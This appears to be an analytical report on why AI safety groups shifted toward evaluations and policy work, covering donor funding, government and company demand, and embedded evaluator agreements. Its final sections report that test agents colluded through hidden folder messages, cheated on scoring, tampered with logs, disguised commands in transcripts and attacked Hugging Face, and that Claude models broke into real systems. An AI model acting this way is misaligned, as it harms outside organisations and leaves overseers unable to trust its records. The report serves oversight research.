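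Donations have since grown greatly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, estimates what each large donor gave to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. The largest donors are listed below.

| Donor | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Main interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Most kinds of safety work |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, effects on young people |
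| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advises wealthy donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | Governance in Europe, international cooperation in Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Extinction risk, including limits on AI |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million | Depends on its evaluators |
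| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Urgent gaps |

With smaller donors included, Manifund's figures total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving still accounts for most of the total, but its share fell from about 72% to 54%. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one donor passes it to another. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so an evaluator that took the foundation's money to test OpenAI's models would have a conflict of interest.

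Coefficient Giving's largest grants now go to research. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its president, Emily Oehlsen, reports $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The 2024 figure is over three times Berger's $50 million because it covers much more than research. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever is $160 million for Resolution, the nonprofit automating alignment theory, which is more than six times what it spent on benchmarks in 2024. It also approved over $70 million for Redwood Research, $68 million for Epoch AI, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to get leading mathematicians working on AI safety. It approved the mathematics grant 12 days after the first conversation.

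A repeat of the 2024 analysis today would miss most of this funding. By November, Coefficient Giving's public lists showed about $287 million of AI-related grants for 2026, but not the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman. The lists also generally omit money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors provided about 15% of what the organisation raised or directed across all causes in 2024, and by 2025 they were providing more than $200 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

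Policy groups and advocates are also getting more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of that and Tallinn is paying the rest. Much like MIRI, Tallinn wants to restrict AI through measures such as certifying data centres, speed limits and off-switches.

Small grants to individuals, which a theorist working alone would have depended on, became harder to get for a while. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to give $5 million to $6 million a year, mostly in grants under $150,000, gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed the difficulty of making grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects through their parent charity. Some replacements exist. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation,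 has made more than 1,200 small grants, nearly all in 2026, and a fund managed by MIRI's Max Harms paid $132,000 to eight researchers for work on corrigibility.

### Why the grant records can't settle it

A grant needs both somebody who wants to do the work and somebody who wants to pay for it, and the records show only the cases where the two met. Suppose a donor funds 20 projects, and 14 of them are evaluations. Either of these situations could be behind it:

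| | Evaluation proposals funded | Theory proposals funded |
|---|---|---|
| Donor prefers evaluations | 14 of 50 (28%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Applicants prefer evaluations | 14 of 70 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

If 70% of a donor's grants go to evaluations, the donor may be steering the field toward them. It may also treat every proposal alike, and researchers had already decided to work on evaluations. The list of grants would be the same in both cases. Only the rejected proposals would show the difference, and donors rarely publish those. Even they would be an imperfect guide, because researchers who expect a rejection don't apply.

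Donors can also shape a proposal before anyone writes it. Oehlsen is proud of cases where her staff encouraged groups to bring bigger plans, and says they consider it their job to help create organisations that ought to exist. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began Project Tailwind to find and fund founders. Its grant records will list a group recruited this way as an ordinary recipient. Advice is even harder to trace. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, for example, advised Barnes's testing project when ARC was getting very little money from Open Philanthropy.

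Some nonprofit leaders also help decide which grants are made. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, relies on part-time evaluators to recommend grants, and its evaluators include MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares.

Donors and researchers were also following the same AI news. Cotra stopped managing Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024 to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. Her shift from funding research to measuring AI looks much like those of the people she used to fund, and a shared belief in short timelines could explain both.

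The collapse of FTX in November 2022 suddenly cut funding for reasons unrelated to anyone's view of the research, which could have helped separate the explanations. Afterwards the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards so much that it would have refused 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, so nobody can tell how much of what followed was due to the lost money and how much to the new technology.

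The histories of individual organizations are more informative than funding totals. MIRI changed direction even though it had enough money to ignore donors, while a funding shortfall pushed Timaeus toward evaluations.

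## New openings in government and at AI companies

Before 2023, groups that wanted to warn ministers about extinction from AI or test companies' unreleased models found little interest. Over the next three years, interest grew both in governments and at AI companies. Some groups may therefore have moved toward evaluations and policy work because of this new interest, whatever they thought of alignment research.

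### The change of mood in 2023

MIRI's leaders gave this as one of their reasons. Bourgon wrote in January 2024 that MIRI had become more hopeful about policy because its attempts to reach the public had gone better than expected. Yudkowsky was interviewed on the podcast Bankless in February 2023, and his TIME article the next month was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI was surprised that many non-specialists reacted sensibly when they first heard about the danger. Bourgon also thought that public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been pivotal in getting people to take the risk of extinction seriously.

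The Senate forum, which Bourgon attended in December 2023, came late in this sequence. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario, which is less remarkable than it sounds because that was the session's topic. Still, senators and their staff listened and took notes, and Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year. The forum probably confirmed MIRI's choice rather than causing it.

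MIRI also helped to produce the mood it was responding to, since Yudkowsky wrote the article whose reception raised its hopes.

### What governments asked for

Governments first asked for voluntary testing. In July 2023 seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. Britain had already set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million, and by September its partners included CAIS and Barnes's team, which was still called ARC Evals.

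In November 2023 Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments and leading companies also agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced one of its own the same week.

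Independent groups had no formal role in this arrangement. The institutes did the testing, and nonprofits could work for them as contractors and advisers, as Apollo did. The institutes also competed with nonprofits for staff. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, became head of safety at the American institute in April 2024.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on the risk they would accept from their models. They agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". In the discussion under the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, one reader was disappointed by the soft wording. A staff member at SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI could help somebody make a biological weapon, wanted the US government to require companies to give groups like theirs access to models before release, a decision otherwise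 left to each company.

The EU went furthest, with an AI Act that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test their models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the outside testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched properly for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption suggests that the drafters weren't sure there were enough evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

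American states asked for less. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved, though they could presumably comply by reporting no involvement. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required yearly independent audits.

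New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53. Like SB 53, the act relies on disclosure rather than compulsory outside testing, but it adds an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

These laws arrived about two years after METR and Apollo became organisations, so neither group can have started because of a legal requirement. Anyone who founded an evaluator in 2023 had to bet that governments would later want one, and the taskforce and the summit made that a much better bet than it would have been a year earlier.

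### What companies asked for

Companies began making such requests sooner. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which Barnes's team examined before its release in March 2023. The practice took more than a year to become routine. The *GPT-4o System Card* of August 2024 names METR and Apollo as outside assessors, but they did their work after the text version of the model was public. For o3, in 2025, OpenAI gave outside testers both early versions and the final candidates. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), the company listed METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as outside testers. By GPT-5, the outside tests covered subjects ranging from deception to planning laboratory work.

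METR's list of model evaluations gives a rough measure of how this demand grew. METR published one report in partnership with developers in 2023, three in 2024, six in 2025 and two in 2026 up to September. By 2026 much of its effort had moved to assessing whole companies. All 12 reports covered models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta, the other developers in METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report, are not listed as partners for evaluations of single models.

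An Anthropic employee and a METR staff member disagreed about what was holding back outside testing. The Anthropic employee said he knew of no outside group that could yet carry out a real audit. The METR staff member thought that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity, especially for jobs that needed little of METR's labour, such as having a METR employee observe how a company worked from the inside. If the METR staff member was right, the shortage of qualified auditors was partly a result of the shortage of access, because nobody could learn to audit a frontier company from outside one.

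Companies also promised outside review in their safety frameworks, the documents that tie safeguards to what their models can do. METR argued for such policies in September 2023, within days of Anthropic publishing the first one. By February 2025 METR had listed frameworks from eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The promises of outside review were weaker than a commitment to be audited. Anthropic, for instance, committed to seek comments from external experts on its own reports about capabilities and safeguards.

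By early 2026, METR could get four companies to cooperate on a single report, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They gave METR access to their internal models and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, so that scrutiny would no longer depend on product launches.

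Most of this demand for scrutiny came without funding. When a company gave METR access, donors covered the salaries, and in the six months to August 2026 they committed about $71 million to METR. The new openings therefore couldn't create many jobs without willing funders. Apollo had more reason to seek paying customers after it became a company in 2026, but it sought them mainly among users of its monitoring product.

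### The embedded agreements of late 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made testing just before release look inadequate, because the agents involved were still in OpenAI's own evaluations. Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. To catch it, an evaluator would have had to be present while the company was training and testing its models.

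In September the leaders of several companies publicly called for outside evaluation. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

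Anthropic moved first with *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), which announced employee-like access for a METR team and evaluation work by SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate. It said it aimed to narrow the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what it knows itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

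OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covered four assessors. The terms for two of them compare with METR's terms at Anthropic as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and conversations with researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts |
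| What the company can keep out of the report | Anything in preset categories of sensitive information; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Apollo's team is examining whether training rewards a model for undermining its overseers, whether tests can provoke a model into doing so, whether models have already tried it inside OpenAI, and whether their reasoning would fail to reveal it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the work's limits as essential. One limit is that Apollo may not publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.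 An employee's remark may therefore guide Apollo's investigation, but it can't serve as published evidence on its own.

METR's work at OpenAI begins with the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, where METR will set its own priorities and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will look inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. The agreement seems closer to outside help with OpenAI's models than to outside judgement of them.

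Transluce published the fullest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, OpenAI covers computing costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff may take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to the same committee.

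Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but he thought it was retreating from the September pledge to the weaker promise in the White House Accord. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled its terms.

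Anthropic's arrangement is also less open than a ban on vetoes alone would suggest. For the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

### How far the groups created the demand

Evaluators and policy groups had spent three years asking for most of this. METR responded to a US government request for comments on AI accountability in June 2023. It advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and the White House's science office in March 2025. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI vice-chaired another. The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that works on AI legislation, co-sponsored SB 53.

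The nonprofits influenced policy, but officials often started the conversation. METR submitted its 2023 comments in response to a published government request, and about a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the EU's code. ChatGPT had given politicians their own reasons to act. The nonprofits had the most effect on the details, because few others could explain what an evaluation was and what access it needed.

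The embedded agreements have a similar history. METR had argued since January 2025 that testing before release was not enough, but no company offered long-term access of this kind until after the summer's incidents. Apollo published its main case for embedded evaluators between 29 September and 1 October, more than two weeks after Altman's pledge. By then the companies had accepted the idea, and the remaining disagreement was about its terms.

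On 18 September more than 100 people, including staff of METR, Transluce, FAR.AI and SecureBio, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, protection against retaliation, freedom to talk with company boards, and the same access as a highly privileged employee. Companies could redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security and customers' data. Each company should also admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. OpenAI did admit several, but its ban on publishing results from internal-only models falls well short of the letter's conditions, because outsiders can't check those models themselves.

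Some people in the field think the demand has grown faster than the science. Cotra values outside checks but thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control.

### The White House's preference for self-policing

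The demand is also mostly voluntary, and the US federal government has preferred to keep it that way. In October 2024 METR commented on a proposed Commerce Department rule that would have required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their safety testing. The proposal grew out of an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Curi (September 2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. Its framework for AI companies was voluntary. One official said the top companies hadn't agreed on what they wanted, and that if they were so worried, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". Some White House officials and AI executives also thought the existing evaluators were too close to the companies. Any federal demand for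 evaluations might therefore go to other firms. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a large defence contractor that already evaluates AI systems for its clients.

Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, approved of the companies' disclosures but thought goodwill was not a sufficient basis for them. OpenAI could legally narrow its September promise by November, and Anthropic could legally end METR's access. Anthropic set a target of 15 December 2026 for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would pay for them.

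## Which explanation fits which group

If one of the four explanations accounted for most of the shift, it should fit which groups moved, when they moved and what happened to those that refused.

If shorter timelines caused the shift, the people who expected dangerous AI soonest should have moved first, soon after GPT-4 came out, and chosen the work that gives results fastest. The groups that stayed with theory should have expected more time or thought quick work was useless.

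If pessimism about technical solutions drove the move instead, the researchers who moved would have been those whose own programmes had failed, and they would have moved when those programmes failed rather than when AI was in the news. Most would have ended up trying to slow AI down. The researchers who stayed would have had newer ideas that hadn't yet disappointed them.

If donors caused the shift, groups with small reserves should have moved soon after a donor announced what it wanted to fund, as Open Philanthropy did in November 2023. Groups that refused should have shrunk, closed or found another donor. If new openings in government and at AI companies caused it, the groups that moved should have been those whose people already knew officials or company staff. Groups that refused should have missed a chance to grow but lost little else.

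### Seven groups side by side

The table describes each group at about the time it moved or started. An empty cell marks a point with no known source.

| Group | Move or founding | Stated timelines | Stated pessimism | Main funder | Official or company demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2023, announced January 2024 | Median of 9 years | Alignment very unlikely to be solved in time | Reserves from gifts in 2020 and 2021 | Invitation to a Senate forum |
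| METR | Project at ARC by mid-2022, independent December 2023 | "Hard to predict" | | | OpenAI and Anthropic gave early access to models |
| Apollo | May 2023 | | Alignment unsolved, and audits alone not enough | Open Philanthropy | Hoped for pilot projects with AI companies |
| ControlAI | 2023 | | | | British taskforce and summit the same year |
| Timaeus | October 2023 | | Unsure its theory would work at a useful scale | | |
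| Orthogonal | Spring 2023 | Too short for governance to do much | Expected disaster in most futures | Long-Term Future Fund, through a grant to its founder | |
| LawZero | June 2025 | | | | British alignment grants opened a month later |

Only MIRI seems to have given a number for its timelines. While METR was still ARC Evals, its team wrote that AI could change the world quickly but that it was "hard to predict exactly when and how" (METR's old home page). The table has too little information about ControlAI to test any explanation of why the group started.

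### MIRI and Orthogonal

MIRI and Orthogonal disagreed about what to do, although Leake wrote in *Orthogonal* that her new group largely shared MIRI's model of AI risk. She set out her group's plan under the pen name carado in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (2023). She expected most possible futures to end in disaster even with the plan, which she thought might save fewer than one in ten.

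She also explained in Orthogonal's plan why the group would not turn to policy. She greatly favoured governance and coordination, but thought timelines were so short that they could gain "a few years at most". She also feared that warnings about AI would impress governments and bring them into the race.

Orthogonal was as pessimistic as MIRI and felt at least as much urgency, but it stayed with theory, so pessimism and urgency can't be enough to explain MIRI's move. The clearest remaining difference is what each thought governments would do. MIRI had become more hopeful about them during 2023. Leake published her plan on 5 May, before the British summit and the Senate forum, and she may have thought differently by the end of the year.

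Another difference is that MIRI's leaders had watched their main research project fail, while Leake had a new agenda and believed in it. That is what one would expect if pessimism comes mostly from disappointment. Leake didn't see the two groups as rivals. If others gained time by restraining AI, she wanted Orthogonal to do the research that the time was meant for.

MIRI had enough money to ignore donors' preferences, but a lack of funding may explain why Orthogonal stayed so small. Leake was looking for funds to hire people, though a group with such an unusual agenda might have stayed small whatever donors preferred.

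The other two theory groups in the table, Timaeus and LawZero, raised money, though Timaeus took up an evaluation project when it ran short. A donor boycott of theory would have hurt both. LawZero started two years later with a famous founder, so its funding is weak evidence of what an unknown theorist could have raised in 2023.

### Apollo's two teams

Apollo Research's founders turned to testing while still believing that alignment research was necessary. In their launch announcement, they wrote that the technical problem "still needs to be solved". At best, auditing would let people try a method, catch the failure in relative safety and try again, instead of having to solve the problem on the first attempt. On this view, testing is useful only if somebody else keeps working on alignment.

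Apollo Research started with a $1.4 million gap in its first-year budget and said it would hire once it had closed the gap. Later in 2023 it was recruiting for both its evaluation and interpretability teams, and planned to make two to four offers for evaluations, depending on funding and fit. It was therefore trying to expand both kinds of work at once, under the same leaders and with much the same donors.

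Companies and governments had an immediate use for a deception test, but a new theory of how networks compute had no buyer outside philanthropy. Apollo Research (2024) reported seven philanthropic funding sources and two commercial contracts in its first year. By that December, Apollo was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and starting with Amazon and Microsoft. The interpretability team needed one large donor, but Apollo was still looking for long-term commitments of a million dollars or more a year for any of its work. It had enough money to cover about nine months' spending.

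Openings in government and at companies are therefore a good explanation of which team grew, but the teams' results could also explain it. The interpretability team's biggest project had disappointed, while the evaluators' demonstrations had reached newspapers and ministers. Leaders guided by results would have made the same choice even without any customers.

Apollo Research's later statements point more clearly to demand. When it became a company in January 2026, it cited the "quickly growing market demand" for its safety research and evaluations as a reason. That May, it announced an office in Washington in response to much greater interest from the US government. But by then it had also put basic questions about scheming ahead of evaluations, which a group simply following its customers would not do.

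### METR started before its customers and donors

METR's origins fit none of the four explanations well, because Barnes was preparing for demand that didn't yet exist. In 2022, months before ChatGPT, the Alignment Research Center was already advertising for people to build measures that companies could tie commitments to. In her talk early the next year, Barnes said people often asked her why AI companies would agree to any of this. Her plan was to write good standards before governments took much interest, get some friendly companies to sign up, and then ask governments to make the standards mandatory. She thought officials would be glad to use work others had already done.

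She began her case for testing by asking how anyone could build an AI that destroys the world. Either the builders wrongly thought it was safe, or they knew it was risky but felt that a rival would build something just as dangerous if they held back. A reliable test would correct the false belief that the AI was safe. Companies could also agree to take precautions whenever a model reached a given test result, so none would have to fear that a rival was skipping them.

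Neither step depends on when dangerous AI will arrive or how hard alignment is. Barnes left alignment out of her tests for a practical reason. The models of early 2023 weren't refusing to do dangerous things, so their inability to do them was the only reason to feel safe.

Barnes made a related argument in a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. People who would object to a rule that slows everybody down may accept one that applies only if a model reaches a certain level of capability, because if they think that level is far off, they don't expect the rule to burden them. Open Philanthropy made the same point when it asked for better capability tests, calling such commitments compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. People chose this work partly because it would make sense whoever was right about timelines, so it is hard to attribute the choice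 to short timelines, though short timelines may explain the effort that followed. Barnes ended the interview by warning that the time to do something useful "is running out".

METR's first institutional-scale funding also came late. Its list of supporters identifies the source as the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. The grant came in October 2024, ten months after METR became independent and about two years after the project began. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), it would pay for developing ways to test whether AI can act as an autonomous agent and for helping companies and governments run the tests. METR was already doing both, so the grant can explain how fast METR grew afterwards but not why it started this work.

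Even so, it is hard to say who followed whom, because the testers helped create the demand that later supported them. ARC Evals said in a job advertisement, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, that its team had made tests for autonomous replication standard and that AI companies had promised the White House they would run them. Open Philanthropy then justified its call for evaluations partly by citing what companies had promised in Seoul in 2024. By this account donors came last, but Karnofsky was advising the testers from early on, and Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's first benchmark call, is now on METR's staff. For evaluations, then, funder demand and the new openings are hardly separate explanations.

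### Campaigning had different causes

The evaluators deliberately avoided campaigning. ARC Evals wrote that it would not "advocate for 'faster' or 'slower' AI progress". In 2025 Barnes described METR as a technical adviser that would happily say whether a bill reduced risk, but said that political campaigning and holding companies to their promises were jobs for others.

Evaluators need companies to give them access, and a group that wants to close those companies' main projects can't expect to get it. A group that chooses either evaluation or advocacy for closing those projects therefore makes the other harder for itself. Treating the two as one movement obscures this.

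The explanations that best fit the evaluators don't fit the campaigners well. Neither companies nor the officials willing to listen to MIRI were asking for a campaign to halt AI, and the largest donors were reluctant to pay for lobbying. Pessimism about research, combined with a better reception than expected, explains MIRI's shift much better.

Disappointment with alignment research may not explain the newer campaigners. ControlAI's founder came from policy work, so he had no failed alignment programme of his own to abandon. Donors liked the established policy institutes' research and governments wanted their advice, which is enough to explain the institutes' growth.

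### What the founders say

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety researchers about why they changed work, so the remaining evidence is founders' and donors' own accounts. Barnes is one of the clearest cases of a person changing fields, because she was an alignment researcher at OpenAI before she started the testing project. In an interview reproduced in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, the host asked when she had realised that existing evaluations were inadequate. She named no particular moment, but said that AI was clearly important and that people disagreed strongly about what was happening, even about what current models could do. David Rein, her colleague at METR, said he had come to evaluations by thinking about how people could check an AI's work on tasks beyond their own expertise.

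She told 80,000 Hours that METR happened to focus on evaluations, but not because they were "more important than everything else". She thought people were neglecting a great deal of basic work on safeguards. Once a group has staff and a reputation in one kind of work, it has reasons to continue that have little to do with why it first chose that work.

A Google DeepMind team's change of direction suggests a reason missing from the four explanations, which is that researchers want to know soon whether they are right. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and turned to problems where it could check its progress on today's models. He pointed to work at Anthropic in which a simple way of adjusting a model's internal activity had beaten more complex methods. No charitable donor was setting the team's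 priorities, though a company has its own reasons to prefer useful results. The wish for quick feedback may draw researchers away from foundational work under any funder, and Apollo would have learned the same lesson from its interpretability project.

Founders also have reasons to describe their choices favorably, as a response to what the world needed rather than to what they could get paid for. The most believable statements are therefore the embarrassing ones, such as MIRI's admission that its main research push had largely failed. The job advertisement that thanked ARC Evals for changing industry practice deserves more caution because it was meant to recruit.

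The account can also change with the audience. Barnes told 80,000 Hours, whose listeners were potential recruits, that a shortage of talent had held METR back more than a shortage of money. In a later appeal for donations, she wrote that fundraising did limit recruiting to some degree, because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. Both statements can be true. Barnes explained the difference in the interview, saying that naming a bottleneck is partly a way of telling people what they should contribute.

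### Too few cases, and the records that would help

Seven groups are too few to separate four explanations, because each explanation may or may not apply to a given group, which makes 16 possible combinations. The dates do little to help, since six of the seven groups moved, started or became independent in 2023.

The table also leaves out groups that failed. A founder who couldn't raise money for a theory institute in 2023 would be strong evidence for the funder-demand explanation, but would be hard to find, as would a testing group that no company would give access to. Groups that changed direction tend to publish an explanation, while those that carried on have less reason to, so the reasons for moving are better documented than the reasons for staying.

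Donors' files of rejected applications, especially from 2023 and early 2024, would help most. The most revealing cases would be groups that proposed a theory project, were refused, and then proposed an evaluation. Many such cases would show that donors were changing what people worked on.

Board papers could settle the order of events inside an organisation. MIRI's board papers from 2021 to 2023 would show whether its leaders lost hope in research before they became hopeful about policy, and whether anybody discussed what donors would think. Apollo's budgets for each team would show whether funding for interpretability fell before or after its disappointing results.

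Staff lists are the easiest records to collect. METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, but not when they joined or what they did before. Saved copies of such pages from each year, combined with each person's previous job, would show how many evaluators had left alignment research. Probably a fair number of the early ones had. When the team was small, Barnes wrote that its largest source of recruits was Redwood Research's training programmes and people who had worked or applied there. Three employees and two people on trial had come from that source. The same lists could trace MIRI's former theorists, whose later work would show whether they had stopped believing in theoretical research or had only lost their jobs.

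## Whether the move has achieved what its makers hoped

In 2023 Barnes hoped that companies would tie their precautions to test results and that governments would later require this. MIRI and ControlAI wanted lawmakers to ban the most dangerous AI projects. By December 2026 outside testers had found things that companies had missed or left out of their public reports. But the testers could not stop a release, and no government had agreed to a halt.

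### What METR learned inside OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three outsiders to study it: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, then a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how some 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart came to work together, and why about 700 of them took part in the attack.

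The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could get in through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They installed their software from a shared server, where they could see traces of one another's downloads, and found they could leave messages there by creating folders. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. By 13 July they had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

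They soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag that came from cheating, so they tried to tamper with the target software, the logs and the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built a transcript check, and the calculated flags would have passed.

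In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents disguised some of their actions by making the record show a different command from the one they ran. All the disguises METR saw were small, but transcripts are overseers' main evidence of what an agent did, and METR's own investigation relied on them.

The outsiders also improved the evidence. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but after METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all, and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI drew on METR's findings for its own report, which came out the same day, 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists things that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

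Three people could not read all of the more than one thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and it allowed METR to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had over 100. METR admits in a footnote that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

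METR could describe what the agents did and how they justified it, but not what in their training had made them willing to do it. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations of root causes. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

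### What outside review changed at Anthropic

Preparing for outside review led Anthropic to discover an incident. In July the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

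The same incidents also count against testing, because testing for dangerous abilities can cause the harm it is meant to warn about, and more testing creates more chances of that. All four happened in tests that one outside partner had built. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the system and the connection was real. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

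METR has also commented on Anthropic's published arguments that its models are safe. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were. Anthropic had already sent METR a revised version of the report, which METR expected the public version to follow. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated AI research, then issued a second review in anticipation of Anthropic's changes. METR's comments presumably prompted some of the revisions. Both times, though, METR influenced Anthropic's account of the risk, and a better account doesn't by itself make the model safer.

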